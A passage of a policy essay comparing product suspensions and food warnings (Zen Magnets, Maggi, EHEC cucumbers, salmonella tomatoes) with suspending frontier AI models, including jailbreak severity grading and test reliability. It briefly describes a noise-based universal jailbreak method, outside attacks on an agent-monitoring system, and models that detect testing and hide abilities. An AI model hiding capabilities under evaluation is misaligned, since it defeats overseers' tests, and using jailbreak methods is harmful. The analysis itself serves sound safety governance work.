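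The appeals court was right that a regulator cannot write rules without forming opinions, but its answer to Jackson's main point is weak. The legal standards differed, but whether warnings work was much the same factual question in both proceedings, and Adler had already answered it. A fresh decision-maker would have easily removed the doubt about his impartiality.

The distinction between official proceedings and outside remarks may matter more for AI. Under this test, a cabinet secretary who explains a suspension in a written order could probably still hear the company's appeal. It would be easier to disqualify a secretary who first attacks the company on social media, even without proof of the kind of pretext Anthropic alleged against the Pentagon.

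In September 2020, Zen Magnets asked the full court to rehear the case. It recalled its magnets in August 2021, nine years after the complaint.

### How reliable the injury figures were

The Tenth Circuit had already struck down the general rule in November 2016 because the Commission had not properly supported its estimates of the rule's benefits and costs.

The Commission had estimated that the rule would prevent about 900 injuries a year and save $28.6 million. It searched a nationwide sample of emergency-room reports for phrases such as "magnetic ball" and scaled up the result. But only nine of the 86 reports it used definitely involved the magnet sets. The other 77 "possibly" did, so the court could not tell whether the true number of injuries was closer to 90 or 900 a year.

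The Commission had also used data that ended in June 2012, just before most companies stopped selling the magnets. Its later figures suggest that emergency-room injuries then fell from about 610 a year to about 510. Incidents reported directly to the Commission fell much further, from 52 in 2012 to 13 in 2013 and two in 2014. The court wanted to know why the country still needed a rule if enforcement was already working.

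Sales had fallen by well over 90%, but estimated emergency-room injuries fell by only about a sixth. Families still had old sets at home, which could explain the difference, but the Commission put a set's useful life at about a year. The more likely explanation is that many of the "possible" cases involved other magnets, which supports the court's doubts about the estimate.

The court's point about the falling injuries is less convincing. Ten companies had agreed to stop selling, but without a rule, new ones could start. The Commission could have made this argument, but it said only that the earlier market was the right baseline. It had also failed to examine what teachers and scientists would lose, although many of them had written to say they used the magnets. EPA lost the dinoseb case for a similar reason.

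### What happened when the restriction ended

The day after the ruling, consumer groups and paediatricians expressed "grave concerns", in a statement published by the Consumer Federation of America (2016). Later medical studies suggest they were right to worry, though the numbers are hard to compare:

| Period | Sales | Ingestions |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2011 | Unrestricted; sets arrived around 2009 | An estimated 16,386 possible cases among children |
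| 2012–2015 | Most sellers had stopped by mid-2012 | A peak of over 3,000 cases in 2012, then a fall of 13% a year |
| 2017–2020 | Restriction lifted | More cases at one large children's hospital |

The first figure comes from a national sample of emergency rooms and is cited in *The clinical and economic burden of rare‐earth magnet ingestion in children*, a study of patients in Qatar. *Ball Magnets Clicked Together on the Epiglottis*, a report on a two-year-old patient, gives the peak and the decline. If that decline was steady, there were still about 2,000 cases in 2015. Another case report, *Esophagogastric Fistula*, cites the hospital study by Shaul and colleagues. The Commission later estimated about 2,400 emergency-room cases a year nationwide from 2017 to 2021.

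These studies compare periods without a control group, unlike the research on Italy's ChatGPT shutdown. Growing awareness among doctors could have raised the later counts, and a single hospital may not be typical. The national figures also include magnets from other products. Researchers disagree on when the restriction ended. *Esophagogastric Fistula* dates its end to the 2016 ruling, but *Magnet Ingestion in Children Management Guidelines and Prevention* (2021) emphasises Jackson's decision in 2018. More children probably swallowed magnets once the sets returned, but the evidence does not establish how many more.

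If so, some children were harmed because the Commission explained its rule poorly. A court that finds such a failure could instead keep the restriction in force for a few months while the agency corrects it. The D.C. Circuit left the Pentagon's label on Hesai in place while the department reconsidered. The restricted company bears the loss in the meantime, so the court should set a firm end date.

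The Commission removed the cancelled rule from its regulations in March 2017 (Morrison Foerster, 2017) and did not replace it until September 2022. The current rule covers loose or separable magnets in products for entertainment, jewellery, mental stimulation or stress relief. These magnets must be too large to swallow or too weak to cause this kind of injury.

Industry groups challenged this rule too, disputing the Commission's estimates of costs and benefits, according to Justia's *Magnetsafety.org v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2025). They also argued that the Commission was unconstitutional because the president could remove its members only for good cause, as the Constitutional Accountability Center's *MagnetSafety.org v. CPSC* explains. The Tenth Circuit (2025) upheld the rule in March 2025, more than eight years after it cancelled the first rule.

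## Food removed from sale in error

In three food cases, officials acted against products that later evidence cleared of the suspected harm. India's food regulator issued an order banning Maggi instant noodles in 2015. German officials publicly linked Spanish cucumbers to a deadly outbreak in 2011, and the FDA warned Americans against eating certain tomatoes in 2008. These public warnings also destroyed sales, but they left growers with much less to challenge in court than an order would have.

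### The lead readings in Maggi noodles

In March 2014, a food inspector in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh took a pack of Maggi noodles from a shop because it was labelled "No added MSG" (monosodium glutamate, a legal flavour enhancer). A state laboratory found MSG in the noodles, the manufacturer Nestlé India appealed, and officials sent a second sample to a government laboratory in Kolkata. Fry (2016), in *Nestlé’s Half-Billion-Dollar Noodle Debacle in India*, reports that the sample was lost in the post for months. When the result arrived in April 2015, it also showed lead, which can harm young children's mental development, at 17.2 parts per million (ppm), almost seven times the limit of 2.5 ppm.

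One old packet was poor evidence about a national brand, so on 25 May Yudhvir Singh Malik, who ran the Food Safety and Standards Authority of India (FSSAI), asked the states to test Maggi themselves. Of the 72 samples he relied on, 30 exceeded the limit. FSSAI's *Order* (2015) mentions that some other companies' noodles had also failed in Tamil Nadu, but it applied only to Nestlé's products.

On the morning of 4 June, FSSAI called Nestlé's managers to a meeting at 1 pm. Paul Bulcke, the chief executive of the Swiss parent company, had just flown in and went with them. They complained that they had not seen the states' test reports, and Malik told them to ask the states. They also argued that laboratories should test the noodles and the spice sachet together, the way people eat them. Malik answered in the order that each part had to meet the limit separately.

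Bulcke decided that afternoon to withdraw Maggi, and the company told the Indian stock exchange at 12:30 am. Malik emailed his order at 11:15 the same morning. He called the noodles "unsafe and hazardous for human consumption" and told Nestlé to recall all nine approved varieties and stop making and selling them immediately. The order set no end date for the halt and gave Nestlé fifteen days to explain why it should keep its product approval.

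### What the Bombay High Court decided

Nestlé sued on 11 June. The Bombay High Court refused interim relief because the company had already withdrawn the noodles itself, but at the end of the month the court let Nestlé resume production for export. On 13 August, it set aside Malik's order and a similar one from the state of Maharashtra.

Kanade (2015), writing for the two judges in *M/S Nestle India Limited vs The Food Safety And Standards Authority*, gave the lack of a proper hearing as his first reason for the ruling. Under "natural justice", the Indian counterpart of due process, FSSAI should have given Nestlé the test results and a chance to answer them. Even the food safety law's emergency procedure requires notice at least one day before an official applies for a ban. Kanade accepted that some contamination could be threatening enough to justify acting without a hearing. He did not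 think this was such a case, because Maggi had a thirty-year record without known contamination, most of the samples had passed, and Nestlé was already recalling the product.

FSSAI maintained that the meeting with Bulcke had been a hearing, but Kanade had the better argument, because a company cannot usefully answer test results it has not seen. Nestlé's voluntary recall kept the company from getting interim relief in June but helped it win in August. EPA gave AMVAC much less credit for halting sales of DCPA.

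The second reason was that the laboratories that tested Maggi lacked either the national accreditation or the FSSAI recognition that the law required, or were not accredited to measure lead. Kanade also found no evidence that officials had followed the rules for taking and sealing samples.

He used his strongest language about the scope of the ban, calling it "most shocking" that officials had tested three of the nine varieties and banned all nine. FSSAI might have argued that the varieties shared ingredients or factories, but it gave no plausible explanation in its order or through its lawyers. The "No added MSG" label could not justify the ban either, because the maximum penalty for misbranding was a fine of 300,000 rupees (about $4,500) and Nestlé had agreed to remove the claim.

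Kanade held that FSSAI had failed to establish excess lead, but he did not rule that Maggi was safe. He also declined to rely on Nestlé's own roughly 2,700 tests, because the court could not tell whether the company had followed proper procedure. With no evidence they trusted from either side, the judges ordered new tests before Nestlé could sell the noodles again.

### The court-ordered retest

The judges had suggested during the hearing that the parties agree on laboratories. Nestlé accepted but the officials did not, so the court chose three accredited laboratories, in Hyderabad, Mohali and Jaipur. Nestlé had to send them five samples from each batch it had preserved. If the lead was within the limit, Nestlé could restart production, but the same laboratories had to clear the new noodles before any went on sale.

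Nestlé India's *MAGGI Noodles are safe* reports that all 90 samples of Maggi noodles, covering six varieties, passed their tests. The company announced the results on 16 October, according to Rediff's *All Maggi samples clear test by 3 laboratories* (2015). Newly made noodles passed in early November, and Maggi returned to shops on 9 November, five months after the ban. Eight states still had their own bans, according to DW's *Maggi noodles back in India after lead scare* (2015).

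FSSAI appealed to the Supreme Court of India, objecting that the High Court had let Nestlé supply the samples for its own retest, The Hindu reported. The objection was fair because a company can choose its cleanest packets. The High Court had rejected the officials' remaining samples because of doubts about how inspectors had collected them, but it could have had both sides collect new ones together. Retesting an AI model raises the same problem, because someone has to confirm that the version the developer gives the testers is the one it serves to customers.

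FSSAI also argued that it had never banned Maggi and had only asked Nestlé for an explanation, according to FoodNavigator-Asia's *Was the Maggi “ban” in fact a ban?* (2015). This is hard to accept because FSSAI had ordered Nestlé to stop production and sale "with immediate effect".

The Supreme Court obtained further tests from a government food research institute in Mysore, with both sides' agreement. It directed that any additional samples come from FSSAI's warehouse with both sides present, which addressed the objection to the first retest. The institute reported in April 2016 that the lead in 29 samples was within the limit, according to LatestLY's *NCDRC dismisses govt petition seeking damages from Nestle in Maggi case*.

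The government had meanwhile demanded about 6.4 billion rupees from Nestlé on behalf of consumers. India's national consumer commission dismissed that claim in April 2024, noting that neither side had challenged the institute's lead results (SCC Online). In August 2026, *Dharmendra Hansraj Kotak v. State of Delhi* (Jain, 2026) ended two criminal cases that still relied on the 2015 readings. The accused shopkeepers and distributors had waited more than ten years.

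The later tests used different packets, so they cannot prove that the original readings were wrong, but poor laboratory work is the most likely explanation. The head of a private laboratory company told Fry that government laboratories were badly under-resourced and that some of their instruments were twenty years old.

Fry reports that Nestlé lost at least $277 million in sales and spent another $70 million on the recall. The judgment awarded it no compensation. Malik's order did not cause all of the loss, because Nestlé had announced its own withdrawal almost eleven hours earlier and several states had already begun to ban the noodles.

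Thirty of 72 samples were over the limit in a snack that many children ate, so Malik had good reason to keep the tested varieties off the market for a few weeks. But he should have shown Nestlé the results and sent new samples to accredited laboratories at once. The first court-ordered retest took about two months. If FSSAI had started a retest in June, it could have had the results around the time the court ruled.

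### Hamburg and the Spanish cucumbers

In May 2011, people in northern Germany began falling ill with EHEC, a group of *E. coli* strains that can cause bloody diarrhoea and kidney failure. Almost 4,000 people caught the infection and 53 died, according to *EHEC Outbreak 2011* by Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR).

Hamburg was at the centre of the outbreak. Its Institute for Hygiene and the Environment found EHEC on four cucumbers from a local market, three of them from two Spanish suppliers. Five people had died by then and hundreds were ill, according to Just Food's *Germany E. coli linked to Spanish cucumbers*. Cornelia Prüfer-Storcks, the city's health senator, announced the finding at a press conference. The authorities named the suppliers, and an EU-wide alert followed.

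The laboratory had found EHEC on the cucumbers but had not yet established that it was the strain making people ill. The news that it was a different strain became public within about a week of the announcement, too late to protect Spanish growers.

Prüfer-Storcks replied that the cucumbers were "nevertheless" a health hazard, because the bacteria on them could also cause disease (Just Food). She was right, and Hamburg would have been justified in removing them from sale even without an outbreak. But finding those bacteria did not justify blaming the cucumbers for the outbreak. Amazon's report similarly left open whether Fable 5 added capability.

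Investigators eventually attributed the outbreak to sprouts grown from Egyptian fenugreek seeds. They never found the bacteria on the seeds and relied on tracing where the seeds had gone. Germany had imported at least 37 tons of them between December 2009 and February 2011, according to BfR's updated analysis. On 6 July, the European Commission ordered the recall and destruction of the batches that investigators had traced, and banned imports of certain Egyptian seeds until the end of October.

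The positive laboratory test had therefore implicated the wrong food, and no positive test supported the accepted explanation. Requiring laboratory proof before officials act would not have prevented the mistake about the cucumbers, and it could have stopped the Commission from acting against the seeds.

### Who paid for the cucumber warning

Spanish trade bodies estimated lost sales of €200 million a week, according to Just Food (2011), and Russia banned all vegetables from the EU. The Local's *Spanish sue Hamburg for E.coli cucumber warning* (2011) reports that the EU gave €227 million to European growers of cucumbers, tomatoes, lettuce, courgettes and sweet peppers. If the Spanish estimate is right, that would have covered little more than one week of Spain's losses, and growers in other countries needed a share too.

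Frunet, a Spanish organic producer from Málaga, sued Hamburg for €2.3 million. The city's health office said the warning was right given the information it had, and that "protecting health comes before economic interests of companies" (Medindia). In October 2015, a Hamburg court held the city liable and left the amount to be decided later, according to Food Safety News' *German court Spanish cucumber grower should be compensated for being wrongly accused* (2015). Prüfer-Storcks announced an appeal. The dispute ended with compensation for two Spanish companies, but neither side disclosed the sum (HortiDaily's *Germany to pay compensation for 2011 EHEC crisis*). Frunet did better than Artegodan, which got no damages.

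Other growers sued over a broader warning and lost. BfR and the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, had advised people not to eat raw tomatoes, cucumbers or leaf lettuce, especially in northern Germany. They based this on a study in Hamburg that linked these foods to the illness. These foods turned out not to be the source, but BfR reports that the civil courts held the advice lawful.

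The differences between the two warnings support these outcomes. People were dying, and consumers could easily follow the general advice, which named no company. Hamburg's warning singled out particular suppliers before the laboratory had finished identifying the strain. The city could have removed the cucumbers and told the public that it was still checking whether they had caused the outbreak.

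### The American tomato warning

Between 23 April and 1 June 2008, US health officials recorded 57 cases of salmonella infection. On 3 June, the FDA told consumers in New Mexico and Texas that the outbreak "appears to be linked" to certain raw red tomatoes. Four days later, it extended the warning to the whole country and recommended that shops and restaurants stop selling three types of tomato unless they came from places it had cleared. It did not ask any grower for a recall, because it had not found the source.

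The evidence was statistical and came from case-control studies, which compare what sick people ate with what similar healthy people ate. Early investigations linked the illness to raw tomatoes, but people kept falling ill. In mid-June, investigators turned to two clusters of cases among restaurant customers in Texas, as *National Outbreak of Salmonella Serotype Saintpaul Infections* describes.

Two studies compared sick customers with healthy ones who had eaten on the same date, 47 with 40 at one restaurant and 30 with 31 at a restaurant chain. In both, only fresh salsa was independently associated with illness. The odds of having eaten it were 37 times as high among the sick customers at the restaurant and 13 times as high at the chain. These estimates were rough because the groups were small. The plausible range was about 7 to 386 for the restaurant and had no upper limit for the chain.

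The two salsas had only one ingredient in common, raw jalapeño peppers. Laboratories then grew the outbreak strain from jalapeños at an importer that supplied the chain, and from serrano peppers and irrigation water at a Mexican farm that supplied the importer. This evidence was much stronger than the case against tomatoes, because two separate comparisons and the laboratory results all pointed to peppers.

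Harvard Law School's *Seeing Red* (2016) explains that cooks usually add peppers in small amounts, so people may not have noticed or remembered eating them. Tomatoes are easier to remember and often appear in the same dishes, so they could have had a real statistical link to the illnesses even though they were harmless.

The FDA withdrew its tomato warning on 17 July and said that jalapeños and serranos might be the source. The first warning was reasonable, since the agency had evidence linking the illnesses to tomatoes, described the link as preliminary and soon published a list of safe sources. Leaving the warning in place for almost six weeks while people kept falling ill is harder to defend. Still, reports of illness take time to reach health officials, so new cases in June did not immediately prove that the FDA had chosen the wrong food.

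### Why a warning was not a taking

Growers in Florida and southern Georgia said they had lost more than $100 million in revenue, according to Law360's *Judge Crushes Claim That FDA Warning Is Akin To A Taking*. They sued under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. American courts sometimes apply this to regulations that restrict property too severely, even if the owner keeps it. They consider the regulation's economic impact, the owner's reasonable investment expectations, and the character of the government's action.

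The growers admitted that the FDA had never prohibited them from selling tomatoes, but argued that the warnings had the same effect because tomatoes spoil and nobody would buy them. A trial court dismissed the claim, holding that a government action with no legal effect on property can never be a taking.

The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for such claims, agreed with the result but rejected that rule. Wallach (2015), in *Dimare Fresh, Inc. v. United States*, explained that informal pressure can amount to a taking if it is coercive. He cited one case in which the government had allegedly required two carmakers to drop some dealers as a condition of their rescue, and another in which a miner received a letter threatening legal action.

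Wallach found no coercion of that kind in the FDA's warnings. Buyers reacted to the information in them, but the growers remained free to sell. The error in the warnings did not change this finding. He was "not unsympathetic" to the growers, but left it to Congress to hold agencies accountable for mistaken publicity. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2016.

The ruling makes sense as a reading of the Takings Clause. If an agency had to pay whenever a warning reduced sales, it might wait too long to issue one. But the growers say they had no practical or legal way to contest the warnings beforehand, and they received nothing like the indemnity that the pesticide law gives farmers for suspended stock.

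Officials' demand that Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes resembled the coercive cases more than the tomato warning, particularly if officials mentioned export controls during the calls. An order is even closer to the coercive cases, since Wallach distinguished the warnings from a directive not to sell. Even an order would not guarantee compensation, because he also noted that governments have the most freedom to act without paying when they protect public health and safety.

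### The choice between an order and a warning

The Maggi ban was a written order, so Nestlé could challenge it and the judges could cancel it. A public warning is harder to reverse, because a court cannot suspend consumers' fear and a correction may come after the crop has rotted. But a warning can reach the public within hours, officials can revise it as they learn more, and people who have good reason to use the product can continue.

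A public warning about a jailbreak in a frontier model would let a hospital keep its software running while it added its own checks. But large customers might still stop using the model overnight, and under *DiMare* the developer would probably get no compensation if the warning proved wrong. A warning might also alert attackers to a weakness the developer had not yet fixed.

Congress could reduce the harm from mistaken warnings by extending the consumer product rules on prior comment and retraction to AI. In an emergency, the comment period might last only a few hours, but the developer could still point out that a test had found a real flaw but had not shown that the flaw caused the danger.

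## How much evidence should a suspension of a model require?

Indian officials banned Maggi noodles based on lead readings that later tests did not support. The FAA made the opposite mistake when it let the 737 MAX keep flying for three days after a second crash while it waited for better evidence. Requiring more evidence means regulators suspend fewer harmless products but leave more of the dangerous ones in use. For an AI model, the right threshold depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

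### A simple rule

Let p be the probability that the reported danger is real, L the harm that a day's suspension would avoid if it is, and C the cost of that day's suspension. C includes the developer's lost sales, the disruption to customers, and the software flaws that defenders fail to find without the model. On average, a day's suspension avoids harm worth p × L, so officials should suspend the model when

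p × L > C, or equivalently p > C/L.

The evidentiary threshold for a suspension is C/L, where C is the cost of the suspension and L is the harm it would avoid if the danger is real. With invented figures of $20 million a day for C and $400 million a day for L, the threshold is a 5% probability that the danger is real, so officials could act on a report they thought was probably wrong.

Now suppose that attackers could do 90% of the same damage using other available models. L falls to $40 million and the threshold rises to 50%. If they could do 95% of the damage, L would equal C, and even certainty about the danger would not justify the order.

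Anthropic's tests of Amazon's technique on weaker models therefore mainly concerned L. Anthropic agreed that the technique worked but thought blocking it would deny attackers almost nothing.

Substitutes can also lower C, because honest customers can switch. If substitutes cut C by 90%, to $2 million, the threshold would go back to 5%. In practice C probably falls less than L, because an attacker can paste a prompt into another model in seconds, while a company that has built its software around one model may need weeks to move.

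The rule can also go wrong if officials apply it to one model at a time. If two companies offer equally dangerous models, suspending only one achieves nothing, because attackers can use the other, so L is zero for each. Suspending both would cost $40 million a day and avoid $400 million, which gives a threshold of 10%. An agency should therefore consider comparable models together. If one of them has released weights, which nobody can recall, the agency must treat its capability as permanently available.

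Officials also need to find out what attackers could do with other models. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports how often models gave prohibited answers to 1,849 requests for help with hacking. The leading open-weight model did so 44% of the time, every closed frontier model less than 16% of the time, and the two best less than 1%. But a model that often gives prohibited answers may still give poor ones, so officials need to know whether its answers work as well as the suspended model's.

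### Testing again after the first order

Suppose officials receive a report and put the probability that the danger is real at 20%. With a threshold of 5%, they can suspend the model. A second team then tests the claim. Its test detects 90% of real dangers (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 10% of harmless cases (its false-positive rate). These figures are invented too. In 1,000 such cases, the results would be:

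| | Positive test | Negative test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger is real | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Danger is not real | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

After a positive result, the probability of a real danger is 180 out of 260, or about 69%. After a negative result, the probability is 20 out of 740, or about 3%, and another day's suspension would cost $20 million to avoid about $11 million in expected harm, so officials should lift the order.

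The threshold, C/L, is the same for a renewal as for a first order if C and L stay the same, but both usually change. Customers who can wait three days may leave for good after a month, which raises C, and defenders can use that month to repair exposed systems, which lowers L. If C doubles to $40 million and L halves to $200 million, the threshold rises from 5% to 20%, and the original report is no longer enough.

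The retest gives a better reason for a higher threshold at renewal. After the retest, the probability is either about 3% or about 69%, so any threshold between those figures leads to the same decision. A legislature could require officials to show at renewal that the danger is more likely real than not, and every model that had failed the test would stay suspended. The higher threshold would change the outcome only if the agency had not retested, because the probability would still be 20% and the suspension could not be renewed. A low threshold for a first order of a few days therefore works well with a high one for renewal. Officials can act quickly, but they can't keep the model offline without retesting it, a step that FSSAI left to a court in the Maggi case.

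The drawback of limiting a suspension to a few days is that some tests take longer, and a very grave danger may justify keeping the model suspended until they are finished. The law could allow one short extension if officials explain what remains to be tested and how long it will take.

### Limits of the calculation

The rule is least reliable for catastrophes. Suppose a dangerous model creates a one-in-a-thousand daily chance of an attack that costs $1 trillion. L is then $1 billion a day, and the threshold is 2%. If the chance is one in a hundred thousand, L is only $10 million a day, and no amount of evidence would justify suspension. Nobody has the data to tell these cases apart. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, notes that developers and government institutes now treat such an attack as a credible concern, but that doesn't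 establish how likely one is on a given day.

Even for ordinary harms, people disagree about L because they disagree about the baseline for comparison, which might be a search engine, last year's models or a rival's latest one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called this "baselining challenge" an open question. The forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

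Officials can't simply borrow a threshold from the developers either. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that setting and evaluating thresholds for hacking risks "can be challenging", although every member has published a safety framework that covers them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says the leading companies' frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority.

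The formula also treats all losses as if money could make up for them. Money can't bring back people who die when an attack shuts down a hospital, so there is a case for giving irreversible harm extra weight. Doubling L for that reason would halve the threshold. But a mistaken suspension can also do irreversible harm, for example if a hospital's security team loses the model just before it would have found the flaw that attackers use. And if nobody repairs the model during the suspension, attackers may wait until it returns, in which case the suspension only delays the harm.

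For these reasons, a statute should not contain a figure such as 5%. It could require officials to write down how likely they think the danger is, what harm they expect the order to prevent and what losses they expect it to cause. A reviewer could then see which estimate was wrong. This record may matter more than the wording of the threshold, since the number of DEA suspensions fell sharply years before Congress changed the legal test in 2016.

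### What different kinds of evidence show

A single jailbreak should hardly change anyone's estimate of a model's danger, because skilled testers get past every model's safeguards. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, had got past the safeguards of every frontier system it tried, though some took hours and others minutes.

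The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives GPT-6.2 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, a 1.4% chance of failing within one attempt to get help with chemical weapons. If attempts were independent, a person who made fifty would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. The decision to suspend a model should therefore depend mainly on what a jailbreak lets a user do.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, for example by asking it to find and exploit flaws in unfamiliar software. If testers give competing models the same tasks, the results are the best available evidence of what the model can do beyond what competing models offer. They do not show whether the public can access that capability. In June 2026, officials had good evidence that Mythos 5 was exceptionally skilled at hacking, but much weaker evidence that users of Fable 5 could get the same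 help.

A real-world incident removes most of the doubt about whether people will misuse models, but it comes late and may not identify the model that helped. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak AI models so that they can troubleshoot weapons and design explosives. These reports are alarming, but they don't establish which model to suspend or whether the group could have managed without one. A hosted model's records might settle both questions, so an agency investigating an incident should ask for them first.

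### Grading a jailbreak

When it announced Fable 5's return, Anthropic pointed out that developers had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is, and governments had no agreed standard for when to act. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it proposed four criteria:

1. capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker models;
2. breadth, or how many different offensive tasks the same technique works on;
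3. ease of weaponization, or how little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack;
4. discoverability, or how easily an attacker can learn the technique.

The first two criteria help to estimate L. The others bear on how soon attackers could use the technique, and therefore on how much a few days' suspension would achieve.

In July, Anthropic published a draft that turns the four scores into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the scorer adds up the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise, for example when no repair is likely soon, but can't lower.

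The draft uses Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, to show why the date of the assessment matters. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. The same finding today would be CJS-0, because scanners now detect the flaw. A suspended model's grade can therefore fall even if nobody changes the model, so an agency should grade the model again before each renewal of the suspension.

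By this method, Amazon's bypass would probably be rated CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests are right, however easy it was. Anthropic had an obvious interest in a scale that gives this result. But the cut-off also follows from the threshold calculation, because suspending a model prevents no harm if attackers gain nothing from the jailbreak.

Adding the scores is harder to justify, because a technique that gives attackers only a little help can still earn points for being broad, easy and public. Multiplying the scores would keep its grade low. It makes sense for a company deciding which report to handle first to be able to raise a level but never lower it. In a suspension law, the same power would let officials reach almost any grade they wanted.

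*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the think tank CNAS four days before Anthropic's proposal, suggested a different set of four axes. Three of them, which it calls universality, unlocks and diffusion, overlap with Anthropic's. The fourth, depth, distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one answer from one that lasts through a long conversation or many hours of independent work by an AI agent. Any standard should include that distinction, because a serious intrusion usually takes many steps.

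The industry has continued to revise the idea. In November, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. The system is based on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams already use to rank software flaws. None of these scales measures how sure the grader is. A jailbreak could be graded critical on the basis of a rumour, so officials need an estimate of p as well as a grade.

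### How reliable the tests are

The 90% sensitivity in the retest example is optimistic for many evaluations. A negative result can mean that the model is safe or that the testers did not try hard enough, and new attack methods can quickly make the result out of date. CNAS recounts that in January 2026, Anthropic reported that more than 1,700 hours of attacks had produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on a wide range of harmful requests. In February, the UK AI Security Institute published a stronger method, which adds random noise to harmful prompts until some get through, then gradually removes the noise while improving the attack text. In April, the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

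The two figures come from different companies' systems, so the contrast between them is only suggestive. Still, a developer that offers a test from last winter as proof of safety should expect an agency to ask for a new one.

The definition of a universal jailbreak matters too. CNAS also reports that the institute jailbroke Fable 5 in single exchanges within hours and in longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the model. Both statements can be true only if the institute's technique did not count as universal.

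Some frontier models also detect when they are being tested, and may then hide an ability or behave better than in ordinary use. If this cut the test's sensitivity in the example from 90% to 50%, a negative result would leave a 12% chance that the danger was real. That is above the 5% threshold, so a negative result would no longer be a reason to lift the order. The problem is less serious for jailbreaks, because a tester who obtains working attack code has shown that the model can write it. It is more serious for loss of control, because that risk depends on how a model behaves when it detects no monitoring.

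Outside testers often find weaknesses that a company misses. Axios reports that the research organisation METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Yet developers do much of the testing themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, which indicates uneven validity and little external input.

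False positives are also a problem. A model may produce code that looks like an attack but does not run, or that any security student could have written. Oathout and colleagues recommend agreeing beforehand on what counts as a violation, testing the model as a coding agent that can run its own programs, and having security experts judge whether what it produces is dangerous. An agency could adopt such a procedure in advance, so that nobody chooses the standard after seeing the result.

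Even good tests will sometimes disagree. If one team's positive result raises the probability from 20% to 69%, a negative result from a second team's equally good and independent test brings it back to 20%. Officials should then find out why the results differ, not just cite the one they prefer.

### Narrower measures

A narrower measure can raise the threshold for a full suspension considerably. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a change to the safety classifier would avoid 90% of the harm and cost $2 million a day in false alarms. A full suspension would avoid another $40 million of harm but cost another $18 million. Officials would then need to be at least 45% sure of the danger to justify suspension. If they are 20% sure, they should order the classifier change and leave the model running. If a positive retest raises their confidence to 69%, they should suspend it.

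Training a new classifier can take days or weeks, so adjusting the existing one may be faster. As a precaution, Fable 5's classifiers block a range of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this range a safety margin and can widen it. A wider margin blocks more legitimate work, and it won't stop a jailbreak that makes a dangerous request look entirely harmless.

The developer can also disable one capability. Fable 5's classifiers already aim to block exploit development for everyone, including professional security testers who do it legitimately, until Anthropic can better limit it to people it can trust. In June, an agency could have ordered a wider block on all searches for software flaws. Defenders would have lost a useful tool, but Legion's legal drafting software could have kept running.

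Limiting the dangerous functions to vetted users would let some of those defenders keep using them. But the developer needs to check users' identities before an emergency, as Anthropic discovered when it could not tell which of its users were American. Vetting also favours large organisations, which officials and developers already know, over small firms and independent researchers.

Switching everyone back to an older model is probably the quickest substitute if the developer still runs one. Customers keep a working service, though software tuned to the newer model may perform worse. This makes sense only if the older model lacks the dangerous capability, so the agency has to test both.

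If the problem is one customer's conduct, officials may not need to restrict the model. According to Axios, the software company MuleSoft sells a control for AI agents that can stop a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. CNAS also suggests strengthening the systems that attackers are likely to target, which would reduce L without taking anything away from the model's users.

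### Evidence that officials keep secret

Officials can have good reasons to withhold evidence from the public. Publishing a working jailbreak helps attackers until the developer fixes it, and publishing intelligence about a foreign group may expose an informant. The risk of helping attackers does not justify withholding a jailbreak from the developer, which needs the exact prompts and answers to fix it. An agency can share these in confidence.

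Intelligence reports are harder to share. The developer should at least get an unclassified summary, as the D.C. Circuit expected in the Hesai case. A judge could read the rest in private, but the developer would not be there to object, and few judges could tell whether code gave attackers a new ability. Independent experts with security clearances could examine the classified evidence instead, much as the European Commission lets outside specialists see confidential files.

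CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA run a standing process for jailbreak reports. They would reproduce the attack and its variants, try it on other companies' models and assess its severity. Both agencies can handle classified material. CAISI could check the evidence, but its review would not be independent because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the June order.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want independent experts to hear appeals against the severity grades that developers give to jailbreaks in their own models. Later, a clearinghouse would receive all reports, grade them by one standard, and alert the affected companies and government bodies at the same time. They base the idea on CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has a professional interest in outside testing. He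 is still right that grading needs outside review, because a company has good reason to play down a flaw in its own product. An agency defending its suspension order has reason to exaggerate the flaw, so neither should make the final decision on severity.

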